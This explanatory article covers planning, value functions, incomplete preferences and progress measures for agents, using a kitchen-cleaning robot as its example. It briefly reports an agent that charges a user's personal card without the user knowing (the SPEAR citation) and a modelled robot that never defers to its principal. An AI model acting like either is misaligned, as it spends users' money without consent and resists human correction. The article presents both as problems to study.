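# Measuring progress toward a partly specified objective and filtering counterproductive actions

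## Goals, plans and value functions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. The people who set the objective usually state only part of it. Someone who tells a household robot to "clean the kitchen" doesn't say whether to clean inside the fridge or whether the robot may throw out last week's leftovers. The robot still has to act, so at each step it needs a way to tell whether an action brings the objective closer, and preferably a way to rule out actions that would set it back. Two branches of the field supply most of the vocabulary for this. Automated planning is the study of how to find a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from numerical feedback which actions lead to good results.

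Suppose the robot finds a kitchen that is spotless except for the fridge, and considers emptying the fridge onto the counter. Most people would call this a step forward, because there is hardly any other way to clean a fridge, even though the kitchen would look worse with jars covering a clean counter. A few definitions and a kitchen with exact rules will help explain why they are right, and when they would be wrong.

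### The kitchen world

Parmar (2002), in *A Logical Measure of Progress for Planning*, describes such a kitchen. She credits the example to Nils Nilsson's 1998 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* and uses it to try out a measure of progress written in logic. The fridge, stove, floor, counters and sink can each be clean or dirty, and there may also be garbage. The robot has six actions, most of which make a mess somewhere else.

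| Action | What it achieves | What it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the fridge | Fridge clean | Dirties the floor and the counters, makes garbage |
| Clean the stove | Stove clean | Dirties the floor |
| Clean the floor | Floor clean | Dirties the sink |
| Clean the counters | Counters clean | Dirties the sink |
| Clean the sink | Sink clean | Nothing |
| Empty the garbage | No garbage | Nothing |

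The goal's six conditions are that each of the five things is clean and that there is no garbage. In this world, the action of cleaning the fridge includes emptying it onto the counter.

Parmar writes the rules as one formula per fact, which planners call a successor state axiom. The formula for the counters amounts to this:

*The counters are clean after action a if and only if a is "clean the counters", or the counters were clean before and a is not "clean the fridge".*

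Whatever an action does not affect therefore stays as it was, and its side effects occur even when the action is unnecessary. For example, cleaning a fridge that is already clean still dirties the floor and the counters and makes garbage. No action has preconditions, so the robot can do any of the six at any time.

### States, plans and cost-to-go

In *Discrete Planning*, LaValle (2006) defines a planning problem as a set of states, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the next state from the current state and action, an initial state, and a set of goal states.

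A state is a complete description of whatever matters to the problem. Six yes-or-no facts describe the kitchen, so it has 2⁶ = 64 states. An action takes the kitchen from one state to another. One can draw the problem as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each action. Planning then means finding a route along the arrows.

The goal set is the set of all states that count as success. Parmar's six conditions specify all six facts, so the goal set contains one of the 64 states. A less demanding goal has a larger goal set. If only the floor mattered, for example, the goal set would contain 32 states.

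A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if it ends in the goal set. The order of actions matters, and Parmar points out that the robot should clean the fridge and the stove early, since no later action can dirty them, and the sink last. The plan "fridge, stove, counters, floor, garbage, sink" works from every one of the 64 states. The same six actions in reverse order leave the fridge and stove clean but the other four conditions unmet. Because one plan always works, the kitchen has no dead ends, meaning states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. This is a serious simplification, since real kitchens do have dead ends. For example, a robot can't restore a jar it has broken.

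The cost-to-go of a state is the least total cost of getting from that state into the goal set. If every action costs 1, it is simply the length of the shortest plan. In *Backward value iteration*, LaValle derives the rule that makes it possible to compute this without listing every plan. Write G(s) for the cost-to-go of state s. Then G(s) = 0 in the goal set, and everywhere else

G(s) = the minimum, over all actions a, of [cost of a + G(the state that a leads to)].

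So the robot can work outward from the goal, one layer of states at a time. Once it has G for every state, it can act without further search by checking where each action would lead and picking the one with the smallest sum. LaValle, in *Optimal Plans of Unspecified Lengths*, describes the function as a kind of guide that leads from any starting state into the goal set.

In the kitchen example, the cost-to-go is 1 if only the sink is dirty. If only the floor is dirty, it is 2, because cleaning the floor dirties the sink. If only the stove is dirty, it is 3, because the robot must clean the stove, then the floor, then the sink. If only the fridge is dirty, it is 5, because after cleaning the fridge the robot must deal with the counters, the floor, the garbage and the sink. Five of the six conditions hold in each of these kitchens, so they might look equally close to done.

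Before the robot cleans the fridge, five of the goal's six conditions hold and the cost-to-go is 5. Afterwards, only three hold (fridge, stove and sink), but the cost-to-go is 4. Cleaning the fridge is a detour, an action that looks like a step away from the goal but belongs to a good way of reaching it, in this case the only shortest way. As LaValle states in *The discrete case*, each step along a best path lowers the cost-to-go by exactly the cost of that step. Every other first action, such as mopping the clean floor, wastes a move because it leaves the kitchen five steps from the goal.

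### Rewards, policies and values

Planning of this kind assumes that every action has one known result and that every state is either a success or a failure. Neither assumption holds for most real tasks. The standard model that drops both is the Markov decision process (MDP). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, an MDP can model cleaning a kitchen when one scrub in ten fails to get the stove clean.

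A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state. For example, "Wash the sink whenever it is dirty; otherwise clean whatever else needs it" is a policy, though a poor one. A policy that also takes the goal as an input is called goal-conditioned. Policies replace plans because a fixed sequence of actions is of little use to a robot that does not know whether the next scrub will work.

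The reward is a number that follows each action, and the reward function defines the objective, as the goal set does in planning. Murphy turns a shortest-path problem into an MDP by setting the reward to −1 for every action until the agent reaches the goal, where the process stops. A robot that cleans the kitchen in five steps then receives a total reward of −5.

The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

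return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ for the one after it, and so on. Murphy offers a helpful reading of γ, as an assumption that the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. A γ of 0.9 would suit a cleaning robot with a one-in-ten chance of losing power after every action.

The choice of γ can matter as much as the choice of reward, as Murphy shows with a small corridor world. The kitchen behaves much the same way. Suppose the only reward is 1, received on reaching the goal. With γ = 0, the robot is indifferent among all actions until the goal is one step away, because only the next reward counts. With γ = 1, it is also indifferent, because the goal remains reachable after any action and a late reward counts as much as an early one. It therefore has no reason to clean the fridge now rather than after a hundred unnecessary moppings.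 With γ = 0.9 and only the fridge dirty, cleaning the fridge first gives a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, because the reward arrives with the fifth action. Any other first action delays the reward by one step and lowers the return to 0.9⁵, about 0.59.

Chance can make the return differ from run to run, so the value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return, the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts in s and follows the policy. Suppose again that the reward is −1 per action, with γ = 1. In the kitchen without chance, the value under the best policy is minus the cost-to-go, so it is −5 when only the fridge is dirty. Now suppose that one stove scrub in ten fails, but every scrub still dirties the floor. When only the stove is dirty, the robot needs 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 scrubs on average and then two more actions, so the value under the best policy is about −3.11 instead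 of −3.

The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. In the kitchen example without chance, if only the fridge is dirty and the robot acts optimally after its first action, Q is −5 for cleaning the fridge and −6 for every other action.

The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would have achieved from that state anyway. A baseline is whatever one compares an action with when calling it helpful or counterproductive. Advantage uses the policy as its baseline, so the same action can have different advantages under different policies.

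In a kitchen where only the floor and the sink are dirty, a robot that washes the sink whenever it is dirty will wash the sink, mop the floor, which dirties the sink, and wash the sink again. That takes three steps, so V = −3. If the robot mops first and then returns to its usual policy, it needs two steps, so Q = −2. Mopping first therefore has an advantage of +1, and washing the sink first has an advantage of 0 because the robot would do that anyway.

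The figures change when actions are measured against perfect behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this version as A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), where the star marks values under an optimal policy. Mopping first now scores 0 and washing the sink first scores −1. No action can score above 0, because V\* is already the value of the best action available. A filter that allowed only actions with positive optimal advantage would therefore stop the robot from doing anything. It would even block cleaning the fridge when only the fridge is dirty, because that action has an optimal advantage of 0.

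### What the person wants, how near it is, and whether an action helps

These definitions describe different things but are easy to confuse. The goal set in planning, or the reward function in an MDP, specifies what the person wants. The cost-to-go, or V, measures how near the kitchen is to that. Judging whether an action helps requires comparing it with some alternative, using Q or the advantage.

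When chance or other people affect the outcome, whether the goal gets nearer doesn't reliably show whether an action was helpful. Suppose the stove that resists one scrub in ten is the only dirty thing in the kitchen. Scrubbing it is the best thing the robot can do, but if the scrub fails, the kitchen is no nearer to clean and the floor is now dirty too. If a housemate instead takes out the garbage while the robot polishes a sink that was already clean, the cost-to-go falls by one, but not because of anything the robot did. An agent that judged its actions only by whether things improved afterwards would wrongly conclude that scrubbing the stove was a mistake and that polishing the clean sink helped.

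The answers to both of the other questions depend on what the person wants. In the kitchen with the dirty fridge, suppose that the person who said "clean the kitchen" meant the surfaces, the sink and the garbage, and wasn't thinking of the fridge. The goal then has five conditions, all of which already hold, so the cost-to-go is 0. Cleaning the fridge raises it to 4, which makes the action counterproductive compared with leaving the kitchen alone. Under the six-condition goal, the same action was the only good first move. The robot can compute both results exactly and still not know which one applies, because the instruction fits either goal.

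## What a partly specified objective leaves open

If a robot can't tell whether "clean the kitchen" includes the fridge, it can settle the matter with one question, because the person already knows the answer. Other gaps in an instruction are harder to close. Suppose the robot's principal (the person or group an agent acts for) says, "Mop the floor, clear out the fridge, put the pans away and set the table." Her instruction leaves at least four things open, each for a different reason.

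| What is open | Why | Formal object |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mop ends up | She doesn't care | A goal set that fixes only some facts about the kitchen |
| Which of two tables to set | She has one in mind, but the robot doesn't know which | A set of possible goals, perhaps with a probability for each |
| Whether the pans go by the stove or in the cupboard | She hasn't decided, and prefers neither layout | An incomplete preference ordering |
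| What happens to the medicine in the fridge | She forgot to say that it must stay | A utility function with more attributes than the stated one |

The mop's location doesn't affect whether the outcome is good, but the table includes it because the robot can't learn from the sentence that the location doesn't matter.

### The mop and the two tables

Suppose the mop can stand in the closet, in the hall or on the balcony. Parmar's 64 kitchen states then become 192, and the goal set for a fully clean kitchen contains three states, one for each place. This goal already describes success fully, so the robot can leave the mop wherever is least trouble.

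The choice of table is different, because only one table will do. A completion is a fully specified goal or reward function that fits everything stated so far. The two completions here are a set kitchen table and a set dining table. If the family usually eats in the dining room on Sundays, the robot might give the dining table completion a probability of 0.8.

Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, propose that robots plan toward a probability distribution over goal states. The distribution assigns each state the robot's degree of belief that it satisfies the goal, rescaled so that the total is 1. A uniform distribution over a set of states represents an ordinary goal set, in which every state satisfies the goal. The approach suits a robot that intercepts a moving target whose position it can only estimate.

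With the tables, though, rescaling hides the difference between two cases. If either table will do, the robot's belief is 1 for each. If only one will do and the robot has no idea which, its belief is ½ for each. Rescaling turns both cases into ½ and ½. To distinguish them, the robot has to assign probabilities to completions. The first case then has a single completion that accepts either table, and the second has two completions with a probability of ½ each. How the robot should then choose between actions is a separate problem, covered in a later section.

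### Why being undecided is not indifference or uncertainty

The principal has considered keeping the pans by the stove, where they are quick to reach, and in the cupboard, which leaves the counters easy to wipe. She prefers neither layout. There is a test for whether she is indifferent, in which case the pans can be treated like the mop.

The small-improvement test adds a small bonus to one of two options and checks whether a preference appears. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, illustrate it with a woman choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. If the two lives were exactly equal in value, an extra $1,000 of salary would make one better than the other, but it seems not to. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives an everyday example. Someone may lack a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio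 and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single utility function fits this pattern, because it would have to give pistachio the same number as both mints while giving one mint a higher number than the other.

In the kitchen example, the bonus could be a hook for the oven gloves that comes with the stove layout. Suppose the principal scores layouts on two considerations, as follows.

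| Layout | Quick cooking | Easy wiping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Stove with hook | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Cupboard | 6 | 10 | 8 |

One common way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions, where a person prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) includes this approach in its survey. The two middle columns can be treated as such a set. The stove layout with the hook beats the one without, since it scores higher in both columns, but it doesn't beat the cupboard, because it scores lower on wiping. Adding the hook produced no preference between the stove and the cupboard, so she was not indifferent between them.

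The same columns can also describe uncertainty, where the principal cares about only one of the two things and the robot thinks each is equally likely. If both columns use the same scale, the robot's expected utilities are the averages in the last column, which are both 8, and the hook breaks the tie. Uncertainty also goes away when the robot learns the right answer, whereas a principal who hasn't decided has no answer to give.

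The two readings also support different conclusions. Suppose the robot learns that she doesn't prefer any alternative to the stove layout. If she has a complete ranking without ties that the robot doesn't know, the robot can conclude that she prefers the stove layout to every alternative. Cailloux and Destercke point out that if her preferences are incomplete, the robot can conclude only that she prefers no alternative to it.

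The test can make someone with a complete ranking look undecided. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has one utility function but can't tell two options apart when their utilities differ by less than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, the stove layout is worth 7, the cupboard 8 and the hook 2.5. She notices the hook, but can't rank the stove layout with the hook, at 9.5, against the cupboard, at 8. A bonus of more than twice the threshold would always reveal her ranking, so the test is worth repeating with larger bonuses. If she still has no preference after improvements several times the threshold, poor discernment is not the explanation.

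### Should the objective stay incomplete?

A designer might treat the missing preference as a defect to fix at once, or build an agent that can act without it. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports and rejects the argument that preferences are complete because people do choose in the end. Someone deciding between two places for her pans has to put them somewhere, but her choice needn't reflect any ranking, and she might choose the other place next week.

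Some evidence suggests that people's preferences really have such gaps. Cailloux and Destercke recount a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000 a year. When the researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% chose the complete clean-up. They asked another 170 people to name the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of the answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Two ways of eliciting the same ranking should agree, so the difference suggests that the ranking has gaps. The evidence is not conclusive, because people may have a complete ranking that one of the methods distorts.

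Benavoli and colleagues give a more practical reason to allow for gaps. Developers often train language models on data from people who had to pick the better of two answers. Someone who weighs two considerations slightly differently each time will sometimes reverse her choice when forced to pick. A learner that assumes a single utility function treats these reversals as errors. In their model, a robot that treats its principal as error-prone and is certain of the utilities it has learned for her never defers to her. If a rational principal can answer "neither", she no longer appears error-prone, and deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives.

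However, incomplete preferences can let an agent go in a circle at a loss, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the pans hang from a hook by the stove. The robot moves them to the cupboard, and the principal has no preference between the two arrangements. Then it moves them back to the stove but leaves out the hook, and she has no preference between that and the cupboard either. Each move passes a check that compares it only with the present arrangement, yet she ends up with a worse arrangement than the one she started with. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. For example, the robot could remember the layout with the hook and refuse to settle for the one without it. Some philosophers call it irrational to let past options shape present preferences like this. Thornley replies that what matters to someone designing an agent is that the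 agent can do it.

Tarsney and colleagues raise a harder problem, which applies to kitchens as well as to careers. Two neighbours each have a kitchen, and neither can rank the two layouts. A coin will decide who gets what:

- Under the first scheme, one neighbour gets the stove layout and the other the cupboard, and the coin decides which of them gets which.
- Under the second, heads gives both of them the stove layout with the hook, and tails gives both of them the cupboard.

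Each neighbour has reason to favour the second scheme, which improves the stove half of the gamble and leaves the cupboard half unchanged. But no result of the second scheme is better than any result of the first, because at least one neighbour always swaps one layout for another when they can't rank the two. So anyone who accepts incompleteness has to give up one of two attractive principles. The first is that a gamble with better prospects for everyone is better. The second is that a gamble can be better only if one of its possible results beats one of the alternative's. Tarsney and colleagues think the second principle would be the more natural one to drop. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) derives a related conflict for preferences in general, provided they are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

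These are serious problems for a theory of what is good, but they seem less pressing for a robot with a shelf of pans. Even if an ideal ranking must be complete, this principal may not have one, and the robot may not be entitled to supply it. Some objectives may also be better left open for a while. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that exploratory work such as research may need goals that stay "deliberately provisional". A sensible policy is to leave the gap open until the principal closes it, while guarding against the circular moves.

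### The medicine, and what the user expected

The principal has a firm preference about the medicine, but the robot was never told about it. Her utility function depends on the floor, the fridge, the pans, the table and the medicine, but the stated one omits the medicine. The robot therefore rates any two outcomes that differ only in the medicine as equally good. *SPEAR* (2026) describes the same problem with money, where an agent completes a booking by substituting the user's saved personal card without the user's knowledge.

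In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) explain how such gaps arise in planning. A planning goal may list only some of the facts about a state, and planners normally treat the unlisted facts as irrelevant. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume instead that the stated goal may be only part of a longer list, the true goal. They call the stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves everything in it but not everything in the true goal.

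The rest of the true goal is in what the person expects to happen. She decides what to say by imagining how the robot will act, and her picture of the robot may be wrong. In *Expectation Alignment*, which extends the account from goals to rewards, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) note that people may not mention outcomes they wrongly think impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. The principal may have said nothing about the medicine because she assumed the robot couldn't open the bin. People may also leave out things that seem unavoidable. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and doesn't know there is a metro.

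"Is that all you need?" is a poor question for the robot to ask, because someone who can't imagine the alternative will say yes. But people can often recognise a requirement they would never have listed, so Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot ask about one fact at a time, as in "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?"

To find the facts worth asking about, the robot uses a plan that the person supplies. In their example, someone asks for a cup of tea and describes a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good leaves. It can't climb ladders. It can, however, work out what the person thinks the plan would achieve, by simulating the plan in a model of her beliefs. The method assumes that the true goal lies somewhere within that imagined end state. The procedure then runs as follows:

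1. If the robot can bring about the whole imagined end state by some other route, it does so and asks nothing.
2. Otherwise it ranks the unstated facts by how useful an answer would be. This depends partly on how well a fact explains the person's plan. A trip up the ladder is wasted effort if any leaves will do, so it counts as evidence that she wants the good ones.
3. It asks about the facts in that order until it has a plan that covers everything she might still want, or learns that no such plan exists.

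The robot asked 4.2 questions on average in the tea problem, out of a possible 8. On 25 standard planning problems, it needed no questions in 13. The saving was small in Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, where one problem with 7 candidate facts still took 6.4 questions on average. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the robot received truthful answers and a correct model of the person's beliefs.

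In the version for rewards, the robot asks "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s?", where s is a state. Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that there may be no single true reward function for the robot to recover. For example, a supervisor might mix up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward function that looks right to her would then make the robot press the wrong switch. She still wants the robot to end up in the safe state, so that goal is what the robot should try to learn.

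In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether several open-weight language models could infer a person's true goal from the person's plan and an incomplete goal. None of the models asked a question, though the prompts did require them to answer outright. The researchers then had the models question another model, which knew the true goal and played the person. With the same wording of the final prompt, Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct goals in Blocksworld rose from 13% to 42%. Qwen3.5-27B's share fell from 24% to 13% in a domain about serving sandwiches, and across all domains, the share of its answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 11% to 36%. The model playing the person often just listed the goals and sometimes gave false information, so it is hard to say how much the questions themselves contributed.

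### Why the wording can't settle it

The four gaps are easy to tell apart in the table above because it includes the principal's state of mind, but the robot gets only the instruction. Someone who says "set the table" in a home with two tables may be happy with either, or may mean the dining table. She may be undecided between a cosy dinner and a roomy one. Or she may mean whichever table is nearer, having forgotten that the varnish on the kitchen table is still wet. The words are the same in all four cases, so the robot needs other evidence to tell which one it is in, such as the household's habits, a plan or an answer to a question.

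The robot needs to find out which case it is in, because what helps in one can be useless or harmful in another. If the principal doesn't care, the robot should take the easiest option and not bother her. If she has a particular table in mind, it should ask which one, unless its evidence is good enough or it can do something useful that suits both. If she is undecided, asking for her favourite may only produce an arbitrary answer, which the robot would be wrong to store as a lasting preference. It would do better to describe the trade-off and choose something easy to undo. If she has forgotten something, the robot should ask about the specific thing at risk and leave it alone in the meantime.

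*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts instructions by how a robot should respond. The dataset contains 1,000 ambiguous instructions to a kitchen robot, each paired with a clear version. An instruction counts as ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences, which rules out cases like the mop. In 42% of the pairs, the answer depends on personal preference, such as whether coffee should go in the ceramic mug or the glass one, and the robot should always ask. Another 42.5% require common sense. The robot shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, and anyone who wants them unwashed has to say so. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should limit its questions here too, but Ivanova and colleagues tolerate obvious ones more because mistakes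 can do more harm. On that reasoning, the robot may ask whether to keep the medicine even if the answer seems obvious.

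## Progress as distance to a goal in planning

Suppose the principal has answered the robot's questions, and "clean the kitchen" does mean all six of Parmar's conditions. The robot now has an exact goal set and can work out its distance from it. The cost-to-go is that distance by definition, but computing it can mean working through every state, and each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Parmar's kitchen has 64 states, but one with 50 such facts has about a quadrillion. Researchers have therefore looked for progress measures that are easier to compute. A progress measure is a function of the state or history that should increase as the goal gets nearer or more likely. Agents can learn such distances from experience, as the next section describes, but planners derive them from a description of the actions.

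### Counting what is still wrong

*Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) presented the General Problem Solver, an early program that used means-ends analysis. The program repeatedly compared the present state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and applied an action that reduced it. The programmers supplied a table that linked each kind of difference to the actions that could reduce it. Later planners could work out these links from each action's listed effects.

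The simplest way to measure the differences is to count the goal conditions that don't hold yet. The Sussman anomaly, a small puzzle with toy blocks, shows how this can go wrong. Gerald Sussman came across it in his doctoral research on HACKER, a problem-solving program that improves with practice, which he describes in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*.

Block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The robot moves one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B.

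Neither goal condition holds at the start, so the count is 2. The only opening move that lowers it is putting B onto C. But this leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three, so the count falls from 2 to 1 while the cost-to-go rises from 3 moves to 4. Working on the other condition first is no better. If the robot moves C to the table and A onto B, it then has to take A off again to get B onto C, so after two moves it is still three moves from the goal.

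In the kitchen, counting fails in the opposite way, because the best action makes the count worse. When only the fridge is dirty, one shortest plan goes as follows.

| Action just taken | Unmet conditions | Cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 5 |
| Clean the fridge | 3 | 4 |
| Clean the floor | 3 | 3 |
| Clean the counters | 2 | 2 |
| Empty the garbage | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the sink | 0 | 0 |

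The count rises at the first step and stays level at the second, although both steps are necessary. A robot that rejected every action that raises the count could only polish the already clean sink or empty the already empty bin, and it could repeat these useless actions forever.

### A measure that never has to fall

Good block-stackers check whether each block is in its final position instead of counting conditions separately. A block is in its final position if it is on the right thing and the thing beneath it is also in its final position. The table always counts as in position. If the goal tower stands on the table, putting B onto C too early doesn't count as progress, because C is in the wrong place. The three moves of the shortest plan put C, then B, then A into final position.

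Parmar generalises this idea. Her measure is a predicate, a property that each object either has or lacks in a given state. The predicate's extension is the set of objects that have it. She calls a predicate P a strong measure of progress if it meets this condition:

*In every state where the goal does not hold, some action strictly enlarges the extension of P.*

"Strictly enlarges" means that at least one object gains the property and no object loses it. So the robot can take any action that strictly enlarges the extension and never have to undo that progress.

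Parmar's first theorem limits how many steps this can take. Each such action adds at least one object to the extension, so the robot must reach the goal within as many steps as there are objects still outside it. When every object is inside, the goal must hold, since otherwise the definition would require an action that adds another object. P can also describe lists of n objects, such as pairs. With N objects, the limit is then Nⁿ minus the number of lists already in the extension.

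To build P for the kitchen, Parmar puts object x before object y if an action that achieves x's condition can undo y's. The fridge therefore comes before the floor, the counters and the garbage; the stove comes before the floor; and the floor and the counters come before the sink. An object has property P, or is "secure", if its own condition holds and everything that comes before it is secure.

| Object | Secure when |
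|---|---|
| Fridge | It is clean |
| Stove | It is clean |
| Floor | It is clean, and the fridge and stove are secure |
| Counters | They are clean, and the fridge is secure |
| Garbage | There is none, and the fridge is secure |
| Sink | It is clean, and the floor and counters are secure |

This works whenever the ordering has no loops and the robot can always achieve the earliest missing condition with one action. Suppose the robot cleans the earliest object that isn't secure. This may dirty later objects, but none of those were secure, because each depended on the object the robot just cleaned. The extension therefore gains an object and loses none.

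When only the fridge is dirty, only the stove is secure. The floor, counters and sink are clean, but they aren't secure yet because the robot will have to clean them again. Along the plan in the earlier table, the number of secure objects runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Cleaning the fridge now increases the count, but mopping the clean floor doesn't, because the floor can't be secure until the fridge is.

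In this kitchen, the first theorem's limit is also the exact length of the shortest plan to the goal. Every object that isn't secure needs its own action at least once, either because it is dirty or because the robot still has to clean something that will dirty it. The shortest plan from any of the 64 states therefore has a length of six minus the number of secure objects, which the robot can compute without search.

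Sometimes no single property can increase at every step. Suppose A sits on B and C sits on D, and the robot has to swap A and C. Neither can go to its final position while the other is in the way. Parmar handles such cases with two properties, so that the robot puts a block into its final position if it can and otherwise moves an obstructing block onto the table. The two properties combine into one strong measure, and a robot that follows it needs at most two moves for each misplaced block.

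### Dead ends and the cost of finding a measure

Parmar's second theorem is the converse of the first. If the robot can reach the goal from every state, some strong measure of progress exists. The proof builds one from the cost-to-go. In the kitchen, one could number the six objects from 1 to 6 in any order and let P hold of each object whose number is greater than the cost-to-go. Every step along a shortest path lowers the cost-to-go by 1 and so adds one object. (Larger problems may need lists of objects to have enough numbers.)

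Together, the two theorems show that strong measures exist exactly where there are no dead ends. Under the definition, every state where the goal doesn't hold must have an action that enlarges P. With finitely many objects, repeating such actions must eventually reach the goal, which is impossible from a dead end. If the goal requires an unbroken jar and the robot can break it, the kitchen has no strong measure, even for a robot that would never touch the jar. Parmar considers applying the definition to a restricted set of states connected to the goal, but warns that the result may be close to a tautology.

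The second theorem doesn't help the robot much in practice, because the measure it provides is just the cost-to-go in another form. Suppose the sink is number 6, and the fridge and sink are dirty. The cost-to-go is 5, so P holds of the dirty sink. The measure meets the definition but doesn't show why the fridge should come first. Parmar prefers measures that are "obvious", meaning concise and meaningful, like final position. Rubik's cube has strong measures because it has no dead ends, but she points out that it would be a poor puzzle if any of them were obvious.

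Finding a measure is at least as hard as planning, since anyone who has one can easily derive a plan from it. Planning in general is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems. The effort may still be worthwhile, because one measure works for every starting state. Parmar believes that most everyday tasks have an obvious measure because people plan them with little search. That seems plausible for kitchen tasks, but she supports it with a few well-chosen domains rather than a survey.

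### Estimating distance by ignoring side effects

A general-purpose planner needs a good measure of progress for each new task without relying on someone to design it. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes FF (Fast-Forward), a planner that automatically estimates the distance to the goal. FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at an international planning competition in 2000.

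Planning languages commonly describe an action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true (its add list) and the facts it makes false (its delete list). FF estimates distance by pretending that the delete lists are empty. In this relaxed problem, a fact stays true once it has become true. The planner then does the following for each state it considers:

1. It lists the facts that hold now, adds everything that the available actions could make true, and repeats this layer by layer until all the goal facts appear.
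2. It works backwards from the goal facts. For each one, it chooses an action that achieves it and treats that action's preconditions as goals for the layer before.
3. It counts the actions it has chosen and uses the total as its estimate of the distance.

No relaxed action can interfere with another, so the backward pass never has to revise a choice and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding the *shortest* relaxed plan is NP-hard, so FF uses a reasonably short one.

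Because FF builds an actual plan, it can count an action only once when that action serves two purposes. Hoffmann and Nebel give an example with two goals that share a precondition, as if washing the walls and washing the door both required a bucket of hot water. The planner HSP, which uses the same relaxation, estimates two steps for each goal separately and adds them to get four. FF's plan includes filling the bucket only once, which gives the correct answer, three.

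In the kitchen, this method gives the same estimates as the simple count. The actions have no preconditions and each achieves one condition, so the relaxed plan contains one action for each unmet condition. The estimates along the fridge plan are therefore 1, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. All the difficulty in this kitchen comes from side effects, which FF ignores. The estimate is more useful when some actions have to prepare for others. If a parcel has to be loaded into a truck, driven across town and unloaded, counting goals gives no credit for loading it, whereas the relaxed plan gets one action shorter once the parcel is loaded.

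If no available action lowers the estimate, FF searches two steps ahead, then three, and so on until it finds a state with a lower estimate, and then moves there. Hoffmann and Nebel call this enforced hill-climbing. With only the fridge dirty, FF would have to look all five steps ahead before the estimate fell below 1. That is easy in a kitchen this small, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of steps. FF also uses the relaxed plan to pick out "helpful actions", a filter that a later section explains.

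### How often the estimate misleads

Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, investigated why such a crude estimate had done so well. He examined 30 domains commonly used to test planners, including every domain from the first four international competitions. To make proofs possible, he replaced FF's estimate with the length of the shortest relaxed plan.

He was mainly interested in two problems, local minima and benches. In a local minimum, the planner can't reach a lower estimate without first accepting a higher one. On a bench, it can reach a lower estimate without any rise, but from some states it must first pass through others with the same estimate. The exit distance is the number of steps to the nearest state that has the same estimate and from which one more action lowers it. The kitchen with only a dirty fridge is a local minimum with an exit distance of 4. Once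 the planner has dealt with the fridge, floor, counters and garbage, only the sink is dirty, the estimate is back to 1, and the next action lowers it to 0.

| What Hoffmann proved | Domains (of 30) |
|---|---|
| There are no dead ends, or the estimate detects them all | 24 |
| In addition, the exit distance from local minima has a fixed limit, however large the problem | 17 |
| There are no local minima at all | 13 |
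| The exit distances from local minima and benches both have fixed limits | 12 |

In the last 12 domains, enforced hill-climbing with the ideal estimate takes polynomial time. The 6 domains with undetected dead ends include Mystery, where trucks deliver goods with limited fuel. A relaxed plan never uses up fuel, so the estimate can make the goal appear reachable even after the trucks have burned too much fuel to finish.

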